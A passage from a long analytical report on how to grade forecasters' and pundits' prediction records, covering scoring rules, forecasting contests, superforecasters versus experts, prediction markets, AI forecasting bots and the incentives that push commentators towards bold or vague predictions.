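Averaging also distorts the result, because it pulls extreme marks towards the middle of the scale. If eight graders say "true" and two say "false", the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". At the other end, 32 predictions average 4.5 or more, so only 30% come out as "false", although 52% of the marks were "false". Neither 12% nor 3% is the share of predictions that came true. A better summary would give the most common mark for each prediction and the number of graders who disagreed with it.

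Luu also considers the 2009 grading inadequate because most volunteers marked only some of the statements. The complaint is fair, but Armstrong gave each of the nine forum volunteers the statements in a random order, and averaging by volunteer instead of by mark changed the result very little.

### How good is a 45% hit rate?

Even graders who agreed on every mark could disagree about whether a record is good. Karnofsky admits there is no clear numerical benchmark, but considers getting about half of one's non-obvious predictions right over 30 years or more impressive, and enough to justify attention to such predictions. Luu applies a much stricter standard, asking whether a reader should rely on them.

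A study of older forecasts shows how the two judgments can come from one number. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper that judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser read the two as claiming 90–95% confidence and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, their Brier score would be

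(0.45 × 0.1²) + (0.55 × 0.9²) = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks their predictions were still interesting and reasonably likely to be right. Both can be true. Two more papers that Karnofsky mentions found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which mean little without knowing how hard the predictions were.

The grade can also depend on whether predictions that come true late get credit. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey, argues that futurists have been far better at foreseeing what would become possible than when. Kurzweil thinks late arrivals deserve credit. He has a $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. He says that if one passes in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his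 vision will still be "essentially correct".

Giving credit for predictions that come true late is reasonable if the question is whether a technology will ever exist. But Kurzweil also writes that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his projects to suit the world as it would be when he finished them. By that standard, a prediction that comes true late counts as wrong, as it did in the scoring of Elon Musk's predictions.

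### What makes a grade trustworthy

Futurists who grade themselves tend to report similar successes. The blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* gives another futurist's marks for forecasts made in the 1990s, with 66% marked correct and 22% "essentially correct". It also calls Kurzweil's own marks "essentially sound". Forecasters should have someone else grade their predictions, because it is hard not to be somewhat generous when they remember what they meant.

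Whoever prepares the grading should divide the original wording into separate predictions and set rules for near misses, late outcomes and words like "common" before checking any results. Two people should then mark every prediction without seeing each other's marks.

Another check would be to show some graders each prediction and other graders its opposite, such as "cables are not disappearing". If most graders in both groups accept the version they see, the wording is too loose to grade.

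Publishing the reasons for each mark lets readers find mistakes. After a reader pointed out an error in Luu's review, Luu corrected it and called it "fairly major", though the correction didn't change the conclusion. Arb published its marks and offered $5 for every cell that it updated because of a reader's criticism. Kurzweil's essay also gives a reason for each verdict, which lets readers see how loose some of his standards were.

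The graders' agreement needs a measure that allows for luck. If two people each mark 90% of predictions as wrong, they will agree on 82% of them even if they mark at random, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders would agree on 82% of the predictions by chance and actually agree on 88%, their kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18 = 0.33, which is much weaker agreement than 88% suggests. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the marks are right, since two graders can share a bias.

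### Language models as graders

Grading by hand is slow. Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, of the organisation Sage, tested whether language models could extract and score the predictions instead. Spicer gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions.

The model found 15 predictions, which matched 10 of Arb's. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. It missed the predictions of a space station and a return to the moon, perhaps because it had merged them with other predictions about space. With only ten matches, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

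The results also varied from run to run. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article, even on settings meant to keep its answers constant. The newer o1 extracted between 12 and 17. A hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the total, so this variation alone could change the score considerably. Both models are now old, and current ones may be more consistent.

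Spicer adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, and expects that more examples would raise agreement to about 90%. A model tuned this way would cheaply reproduce the scores of Arb's graders, including any mistakes they made. To give a second opinion, the model would need instructions that nobody had tuned to match Arb's, and people would have to check a random sample of its scores.

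Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a language model to grade decade-old Hacker News threads. Forum comments are harder to grade than Asimov's article, because few commenters state a deadline or a threshold. The model has to interpret what a commenter was predicting as well as judge whether it happened, and it does both with information about how the decade turned out. It can therefore misread a vague remark as a forecast of whatever came next. Running the same model again wouldn't reveal this error, because every run would have the same hindsight.

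## Do forecasters and prediction markets beat commentators on the same questions?

Hit rates from different lists are hard to compare because the questions differ. In January 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a contest that avoided this problem. He and two amateur statisticians, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, asked 508 people to put probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Some of the questions came from lists that the commentator Matt Yglesias and Vox's Future Perfect had published with their own probabilities, so both could be scored against hundreds of people who had answered the same questions.

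### Two commentators in a field of 508

Yglesias finished at the 46th percentile and Future Perfect at the 17th, according to Astral Codex Ten (2023). Someone who answered 50% to every question in the full contest would have finished at the 11th. Alexander, who does not claim to be a great forecaster, finished at the 54th.

Alexander called the two commentators' results a quick calculation that nobody had double-checked. The results cover only the questions that each commentator had answered, and neither had agreed to take part. The entrants probably also had a few more weeks of news, because they answered after the lists came out. But Alexander told them to spend no more than five minutes on each question, while Yglesias and Vox's writers chose their own subjects and could take as long as they liked.

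The contest's grading was also stricter than the commentators' own. Yglesias had marked "Will Nancy Pelosi announce plans to retire?" as true, although Pelosi had said only that she would step down as Democratic leader. Future Perfect had given itself partial credit for a forecast about the social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the damage done by a tonne of emissions, because officials had announced plans that might lead to the higher figure. Both questions were false as written. The organisers also forgot that Eric Lander, a science adviser who resigned, held Cabinet rank. An entrant pointed out flaws in the grading, and the corrections moved a few very confident people by several dozen places.

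The most direct evidence covers two commentators, Yglesias and Vox, in one year. It suggests that they were no better than typical readers of a blog about forecasting, who probably forecast better than the general public. Yglesias and Vox are unusual in publishing probabilities and grading themselves. Commentators who do neither may well be worse, but the contest could not test them.

### How good was the winner?

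The organisers added up each entrant's log scores. Always saying 50% costs 0.693 per question and gave a total of 40.21, which implies that the total covers

40.21 ÷ 0.693 = 58 questions.

A footnote says that the scores cover the 61 questions for which prediction markets had prices, but 61 questions would give 42.3. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, scored 25.68. Over 58 questions that is 0.443 each, and

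e^(−0.443) = 0.64,

so Kupyn gave an average probability of 64% to what actually happened. (This is a geometric average, which low values pull down sharply.) If the winning score covers 61 questions the figure is 66%, and if it covers all 71 it is 70%. A forecaster who was 84% sure of every answer, and right 84% of the time, would have done about as well as Kupyn did over 58 questions.

Even this probably overstates the winner's skill. Kupyn told Alexander that the aim was to maximise the chance of coming first. Honest probabilities give the best expected log score, but an entrant can improve the chance of winning by taking more risk. Kupyn thought others were underrating a Russian invasion and its effects on inflation and asset prices, and so gave those outcomes higher probabilities than seemed right for each one alone. Without the invasion, Kupyn expected to have done much worse than the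 average entrant. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, also admitted to being deliberately overconfident.

### What happened in the second contest

About 3,300 people answered fifty questions for the 2023 contest, again with a five-minute limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) doesn't score commentators' lists, but it shows which of the first year's results held up.

| | 2022 percentile | 2023 percentile |
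|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84 | 70 |
| Average of all entrants | 84 | 95 |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97 | Between 95 and 98 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | – | 98 |
| Prediction markets | 99.5 (mostly Manifold) | 89 (Manifold) |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5 |

Averaged forecasts did well in both years because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. The average of the superforecasters beat the average of everyone, although there were only 12 superforecasters in the first contest and 56 in the second. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also combines many people's probabilities, but gives more weight to those with better records.

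The markets' results were much less stable. In 2022 most of the prices came from tiny markets on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, and many had fewer than ten traders. These prices still beat all but two or three of the entrants. Marks and Neyman thought this was because people trade only on subjects they know about, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything. The traders also had no time limit. In 2023 the Manifold markets had about 150 traders each, yet they did worse than the median of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done.

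One year of fifty questions is a small sample, and a single surprise can favor bad forecasters. Bitcoin started 2023 at about $16,500 and ended it at $43,000. Good forecasters were more likely than bad ones to expect a rise, but less likely to expect one that large, so the bad ones did better on the question about $30,000.

Five of the 15 best entrants from 2022 returned in 2023 and averaged the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest to luck. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, may be an exception. Karger came seventh in 2022 and outscored all but four people in 2023. In 2023 Karger competed in a separate section that allowed unlimited research and let entrants see everyone else's guesses. Karger started from Manifold's prices and the forecasts of superforecasters who had given sensible odds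 on the stock market and bitcoin, then adjusted any results that looked badly wrong.

### Do forecasters beat domain experts?

Yglesias and Vox's writers are generalists, and commentators who specialize in a subject might do better. The best-known evidence against that comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team Tetlock helped lead in the IARPA tournament. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams. Their accuracy held up the following year, which would not have happened if they had just been lucky. Newspapers and many later writers repeated a more dramatic claim, that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified information.

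When technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the studies they could find, they judged that this claim was a misreading. It rests mainly on a paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the project's forecasts with prices on a prediction market for intelligence analysts. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method had 0.15, about 35% lower. But the project's forecasters had not used a market. They had entered probabilities, and a formula combined these in three steps:

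1. It took the most recent forecast from each of a selection of people.
2. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise or better results on psychological tests.
3. It pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%.

The third step makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If each of them reaches 70% alone, someone with all their evidence would usually be more confident. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%.

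Other results from the study suggest that the formula explains much of the gap. When the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done with the formula applied to their probabilities. The researchers also picked the best method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

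The study also had no superforecaster-only group, as Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed to the reviewers. The pool combined a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary forecasters. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for policymakers, replied to the review that the analysts may not count as experts either. They chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble.

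The better comparisons show a small gap or none. In the study that the reviewers considered the best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, still unpublished at the time, had compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they were not similarly confident that forecasters beat experts. Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, objected that most of the studies did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining forecasters and experts. Both points are fair, but the first also means that nobody had shown superforecasters beating experts.

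This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that specialists and well-informed outsiders forecast about equally well. It gives no reason to think a knowledgeable commentator must forecast worse than a generalist. The reviewers thought it possible, at 33% confidence, that experts with basic training and regular practice could match the best forecasters, but few commentators get that practice.

Two comparisons now under way should add to this evidence. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares experts' probabilities for six events with those of the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies. The second comparison, a Metaculus (2026) tournament that ends on 1 January 2027, is closer to a test of punditry. It matches the Metaculus community against the Spanish data journalist Kiko Llaneras,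 and the prize pool grows by $2,500 if the community wins.

### When a market price is a good benchmark

Market prices are the easiest benchmark for a roundup, since a grader can look them up on the day it appears. technicalities and colleagues found that a group's carefully combined probabilities usually beat markets with few trades. Yagudin quotes Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, who improved their polls step by step but found that "it proved stubbornly hard to improve prediction markets". Real money might make markets more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. Of three studies the reviewers cite, one found real-money markets more accurate than play-money ones outside sport, and all three found little difference on sport.

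By 2026, real-money prediction markets had grown into a multi-billion-dollar industry, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The article also reports a claim by the founder of one AI company that its system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange. If that is true, many of Kalshi's prices were wrong by enough to cover trading costs. The founder did not expect to repeat this result, because the system had already made the easiest profits and rivals were now competing for the rest. The story is weak evidence about prices in general, since founders who lost money have less reason to report it, but it suggests that prices in small markets are less trustworthy than those in busy ones.

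Forecasters can sometimes beat even busy markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In September 2025 they put 100% on a cut while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the cut came. The difference in accuracy on that question is tiny, since a forecast of 92% gets a Brier score of 0.006 and a perfect forecast gets 0. If the Fed had held rates, the 100% forecast would have received an infinitely bad log score. A stronger example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung towards no further rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. However, Good Judgment sells these forecasts, and it chose the examples.

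Prices are least reliable for the kind of question that roundups ask, with an answer up to a year away. Suppose an event has a 97% chance of happening by next December, and savings accounts pay 4%. A contract that pays $1 next December is then worth

$0.97 ÷ 1.04 = $0.93

today, so the price may stay at 93 cents even if every trader agrees on 97%. By the same arithmetic, a long shot with a 3% chance may stay near 7 cents, because correcting it would earn less than the bank does. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on stakes. Otherwise a grader who reads year-ahead prices literally will treat safe predictions as slightly harder than they were.

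The contract's wording also matters. Alexander warns that some traders look for resolution criteria that differ from the ordinary meaning of the question. The price then reflects those criteria, while the pundit's prediction uses the ordinary meaning.

### AI forecasters by late 2026

A human benchmark takes time and money, and until recently machines were too inaccurate to replace it. Metaculus has run a series of tournaments that test bots against its Pros, professional forecasters with excellent records. A bot here is a program that searches the news and asks one or more language models for a probability. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells the model to consider what would happen if nothing changed, and that good forecasters lean towards that outcome. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and a team of ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from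 the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection, and then combined each team's forecasts.

The result is a head-to-head score, 100 times the average difference in log scores on yes-or-no questions. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The last column below converts each score into the probability the bots gave the true outcome when the Pros gave it 70%. The conversion is approximate because the tournaments also include questions with numerical answers.

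| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports these scores and finds that the latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. The best people still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team also lowered its score. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, much as a crowd of everyone does worse than a crowd of superforecasters.

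A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete for the same prizes. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer edition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Bots finished first and second in September, according to an Economist article that Jutarnji list published in Croatian as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026).

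A second benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, has produced similar results. It scores AI systems on questions about data series, such as share prices, and on questions from forecasting sites and markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

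Good Judgment disputes this comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. The superforecasters mostly worked alone, with little chance to update, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that each question had about eight forecasters, against 16 or more in the company's normal work. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI.

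The company's most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. When the institute showed market prices to GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. A system that repeats the market's price will score well without forecasting. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on Fed decisions in which an AI system did only as well as the market and listed market trackers among its main sources in its explanations.

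Some of these objections don't apply to Metaculus's results, because its Pros forecast in 2026 on the same questions as the bots. The Pros still won, but only narrowly. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as saying that Pros lead "by a large margin", but that describes the seasons up to mid-2025. Metaculus's questions usually close within a few months, so the near-tie may not extend to longer-term ones. By November, Alexander (2026) considered the matter settled for traditional questions, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". Alexander put ordinary chatbots about six months behind. The matter remains open for some other types, including conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

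It is unclear how much better AI systems can get at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is chance and good human forecasters are already near the limit. The 2026 results cannot test this prediction yet, since AI would be level with people now whether it was going to surpass them or had reached the same limit.

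### Using a machine to check a roundup

A forecasting system that only matches good forecasters is still useful for checking prediction roundups, because it is fast and cheap. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds and similar infections in the US was to halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. The estimate from Preseen's system was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. Their agreement does not show that any of them is right, but at $8 per question, a grader could get estimates for a list of twenty predictions for about $160 on the day the list appeared.

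A benchmark probability for each prediction would measure how hard it was, which the published hit rates don't do. The Financial Times got 13 of its 20 predictions for 2025 right. If a benchmark had given the writers' answers an average chance of 50%, the expected score would have been 10, and they would have beaten it by three. At 75%, the expected score would have been 15, and they would have fallen two short. Luck alone moves such a count by about two in either direction, so one list would still prove little. But a grader could combine the results of many lists, because each prediction would have its own estimate of difficulty.

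A grader has to collect the forecasts before the outcomes are known, because a model trained afterwards may have seen the outcomes in its training data, and a model with a search engine can look them up. When the Financial Times tested a model on old Fed decisions, it had to control for information already in the training data. Old lists of predictions are therefore much harder to benchmark than new ones.

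Someone also has to turn each prediction into a question. In Good Judgment's trials, AI models did this poorly on complex subjects. The models relied on nonexistent data, wrote ambiguous resolution criteria and missed the political context. The thresholds matter as much here as they did for Brynjolfsson's dashboards, so a person should write the criteria, or at least check them, before the model makes a forecast.

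Copying matters less here, because a machine that repeats a market price still gives the grader the market's estimate, which is a reasonable benchmark. Predictions without a market are harder to benchmark. They are often vague or unusual, and nobody has tested the machines on predictions of that kind. Good Judgment argues that machines are weakest where data are sparse and conditions are changing, and Hatch told the New York Times that they are "backward looking by definition". A machine's benchmark is therefore likely to be better for a forecast of bitcoin's price than for one about a peace deal.

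People who trust AI forecasters can still find it hard to accept an answer they dislike. Alexander asked two of them for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centers, and got 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the range in which AI forecasters are probably good. He may be right, since their record consists mostly of short-term questions. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they contradicted one of his beliefs.

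## What do commentators gain by being bold or vague?

Tournament forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Commentators answer mostly to editors, clients and audiences, who reward other things. Some of these rewards encourage bold predictions and others encourage vague ones, and economists and psychologists have studied several of them separately.

### Ten forecasters and one prize

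When newspapers survey economists, they usually write about the most accurate forecaster and not the worst ones. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models how this affects forecasts. In the model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on the odds. Employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, and everyone who forecast the right figure shares the publicity.

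Suppose ten forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. The publicity is worth $10,000. If all ten say 2%, each has a 60% chance of a tenth of the prize, which is worth $600. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 20% chance of the whole prize, which is worth $2,000. People keep switching until nobody can gain by it:

| Growth forecast | Chance of being right | Forecasters who choose it | Expected prize for each | Expected squared error |
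|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2 | $1,000 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 60% | 6 | $1,000 | 0.4 |
| 3% | 20% | 2 | $1,000 | 1.4 |

The forecasts now copy the odds. In general, when only publicity matters,

n(x) = N × f(x),

where N is the number of forecasters, f(x) is the probability of outcome x and n(x) is the number of people who forecast it. Readers would see a profession split three ways, although all ten forecasters believe exactly the same thing.

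Penalizing errors brings the forecasts back together. If employers also deduct $500 times the squared error, eight people say 2%, one goes higher and one goes lower. If the $500 is raised above $1,400, all ten say 2%.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators published each December over twenty years. They expected independent consultants, who need attention to win clients, to stray furthest from the average forecast, and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay closest. The independents strayed by 0.82 percentage points on average, banks by 0.41 and industrial companies by 0.37. The average forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, so a firm that cared only about accuracy could have done well by copying it.

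This evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. The type of employer explains only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus, and independent consultants may also have unusual opinions or overrate their own judgment. The economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann favored overconfidence as the explanation. In their interest rate data, a forecaster who moved 10 hundredths of a point away from the previous month's average forecast added 5.6 to 7.9 hundredths to the error, so more than half of a typical departure was a mistake.

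Competition can also distort probabilities. According to LeCompte, a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed that forecasters who care about beating each other have good reason to state extreme probabilities. Ryan Kupyn, who won the 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest, did so deliberately.

A forecaster who wants to keep a good reputation may stay close to what people already expect. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares this behavior with a contest that only one person can win, where forecasts end up too far apart. When forecasters want to look well informed and the audience takes their forecasts at face value, they shade them towards the prevailing expectation, because being badly wrong makes them look ignorant only if they are wrong alone. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, partly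 confirmed this theory. People reported more truthfully when there was more uncertainty, as the theory implies, but they also behaved in two ways that it did not predict.

Roundup writers probably face a mixture of the two situations. A consultant with a new firm has little reputation to lose and a lot of attention to gain. Laster and colleagues also describe the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the desktop card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. It holds that journalists call a forecaster who is always gloomy whenever they need a gloomy quotation, even if that forecaster is never right.

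### The forecaster who called the crash

Bold forecasters gain even more if audiences treat one correct prediction of an extreme event as proof of skill. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hunch predict them often and are sometimes right.

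Suppose that 10 of 100 analysts are reckless and predict a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence, while the other 90 are careful. Then a crash comes that five of the reckless analysts and three of the careful ones had predicted. Television producers will call these eight people, five of whom are reckless, although reckless analysts make up only a tenth of the profession.

Denrell and Fang supported their model with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a Wall Street Journal survey. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian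 jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

A critic on the blog Daily Speculations complained that the survey data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005. The objection is fair, because three years contain few extreme outcomes and one unusual analyst can dominate the results. Some of the bold forecasters may also have been seeking publicity, not misjudging the odds. Denrell says that he and Fang chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions, but Laster and colleagues list it among those that reward the winner with publicity, in this case a separate article. Either way, a reader has good reason to distrust these forecasters' next predictions.

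Commentators can also become heroes by luck alone. In *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, the journalist Dan Gardner discusses an octopus that "predicted" eight World Cup results in a row, and puts the odds of calling eight coin flips correctly at one in 256. If 5,000 pundits guessed at random, about 20 of them would get all eight right. They would probably mistake their luck for skill, as people who guessed random events correctly tended to do in an experiment that Chicago Booth describes. Those people also thought they could help others repeat their success.

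### Why confidence sells

Audiences usually have to choose a commentator before anyone knows who is right, and confidence is one of the few things they can see. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three experiments in which people sold advice. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competition between them made the overconfidence worse.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* quotes a 2009 New Scientist report on an experiment by Don Moore. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was, but not the advice. More confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been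 wrong before, but confidence had a larger effect. When each buyer could only accept or refuse a single adviser, the trend toward more precise answers disappeared.

People are much less forgiving when they can easily see who was right. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) also used photographs, with fictional advisers who were either about 95% or about 30% sure. In the second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, guessed a weight, heard the advice and then revised their guess. One group learned for free whether the adviser had been right, another never found out, and a third could pay to find out. The table shows how far people moved, on average, from their first guess towards the adviser's figure.

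| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the top row is small enough to be due to chance. People in that group followed accurate advisers and gave their lowest credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. In the other two groups, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate.

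The people who most needed feedback were the least likely to buy it. Among those who had the option, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of people with an unconfident one. Feedback was expensive, costing one lottery ticket when people could earn at most two per photograph. Looking up a pundit's old predictions also takes a lot of work for a small benefit.

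Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisers knowingly exaggerate their confidence because they think it benefits them. That would help explain Tetlock's finding that the experts most in demand were the most overconfident.

### Baseball pundits on Twitter

In *Pundits*, Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten (2013) looked for the same effect in a real market. They collected more than a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. Among accounts that claimed sports expertise, they classed those Twitter had verified as belonging to a well-known person as professional and the rest as amateur. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, but not a prediction that it would "beat" the other.

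| | Followers gained by perfect accuracy | Followers gained by constant confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

The comparison controls for account age, number of tweets and how much the owner engaged with other users. Amateurs have no network to hire them, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public, not television producers.

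The figures probably overstate how little the public cares about accuracy, because neither group was very accurate. According to a press report that Shannon (2013) reposted in *For pundits, it's better to be confident*, the professionals were correct 47% of the time and the amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss. Luck alone typically moves the hit rate of an account with 27 predictions, such as ESPN's, by about ten percentage points, so it was sensible for followers to ignore such differences.

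The measure of confidence is also loose. "Destroy" is a livelier word than "beat", so some of the extra followers may have come for entertainment. People build followings over years, while the predictions came from a single playoff season, and popular accounts may write more colourfully. The study is good evidence that popularity and strong language go together, but weaker evidence that confidence attracts followers.

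### Credit without risk

A vague prediction can earn some credit if the event happens, and the commentator has an excuse if it doesn't. Whether this beats a firm prediction depends on how well the audience remembers mistakes. Suppose a firm prediction that comes true earns a commentator 10 points of reputation, a vague one that fits earns 5, and a firm one that fails costs 10 if anyone remembers it. For a bank with a 50% chance of failing, the average results are:

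| Prediction | Audience remembers misses | Audience forgets misses |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank will fail this year" | 0 | 5 |
| "The bank could fail this year" | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The points are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. If the audience forgets predictions, commentators gain from making firm ones, even unlikely ones. If the audience remembers, the firm version earns more points only when the bank is more than two-thirds likely to fail. In a related result, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when an audience allows for forecasters' wish to look good, the forecasts stop leaning towards the expected answer but become imprecise.

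Some forecasts include two excuses in case they turn out wrong, as in this example from *Forecasting tournaments* (2014): "All else equal, if we go down path x, this outcome might happen."

Publishers that grade their own predictions do give themselves credit for vague ones. Bloomberg Businessweek had written that presidential elections in Mexico and Brazil could take radical turns. Its *What We Got Right (and Wrong) in 2018* follows that prediction with Mexico's turn to the left under Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The prediction would have been just as defensible if both countries had elected moderates.

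A caveat can earn a commentator credit for a wrong prediction. In MoneyWeek's *Here's how my top 12 predictions did in 2016*, the columnist had tentatively picked Hillary Clinton to win the presidency, but worried that voters were sick of the establishment. The columnist rated this "Right about the sentiment, wrong about the call" and took one point. The twelve predictions could earn between −12 and 24 points in total, so a plain miss apparently scored −1, and the caveat was worth two points in a final score of 12.

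Publishing a long list of predictions protects its editors in a similar way. Introducing the 2016 predictions of Breakingviews, Holding (2016) wrote that the Federal Reserve "may wind up having to cut" interest rates by the end of the year. *What's ahead for 2016?*, a summary of the same collection by the parent company, Thomson Reuters, includes a prediction that the Fed would raise rates again. Both could have come true if the Fed had raised rates and then reversed itself. The Fed raised rates in December 2016 and did not cut them that year, but if it had cut them, the editors could still have pointed to a correct prediction.

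### Predicting demand for one's own product

Some forecasters gain if their prediction comes true or if other people believe it. A software executive who predicts that every firm will soon buy the kind of software their company sells is partly advertising. An investor who predicts a boom may own shares that would rise in one. Pessimism can also be profitable, since worried clients buy more advice from political-risk consultancies.

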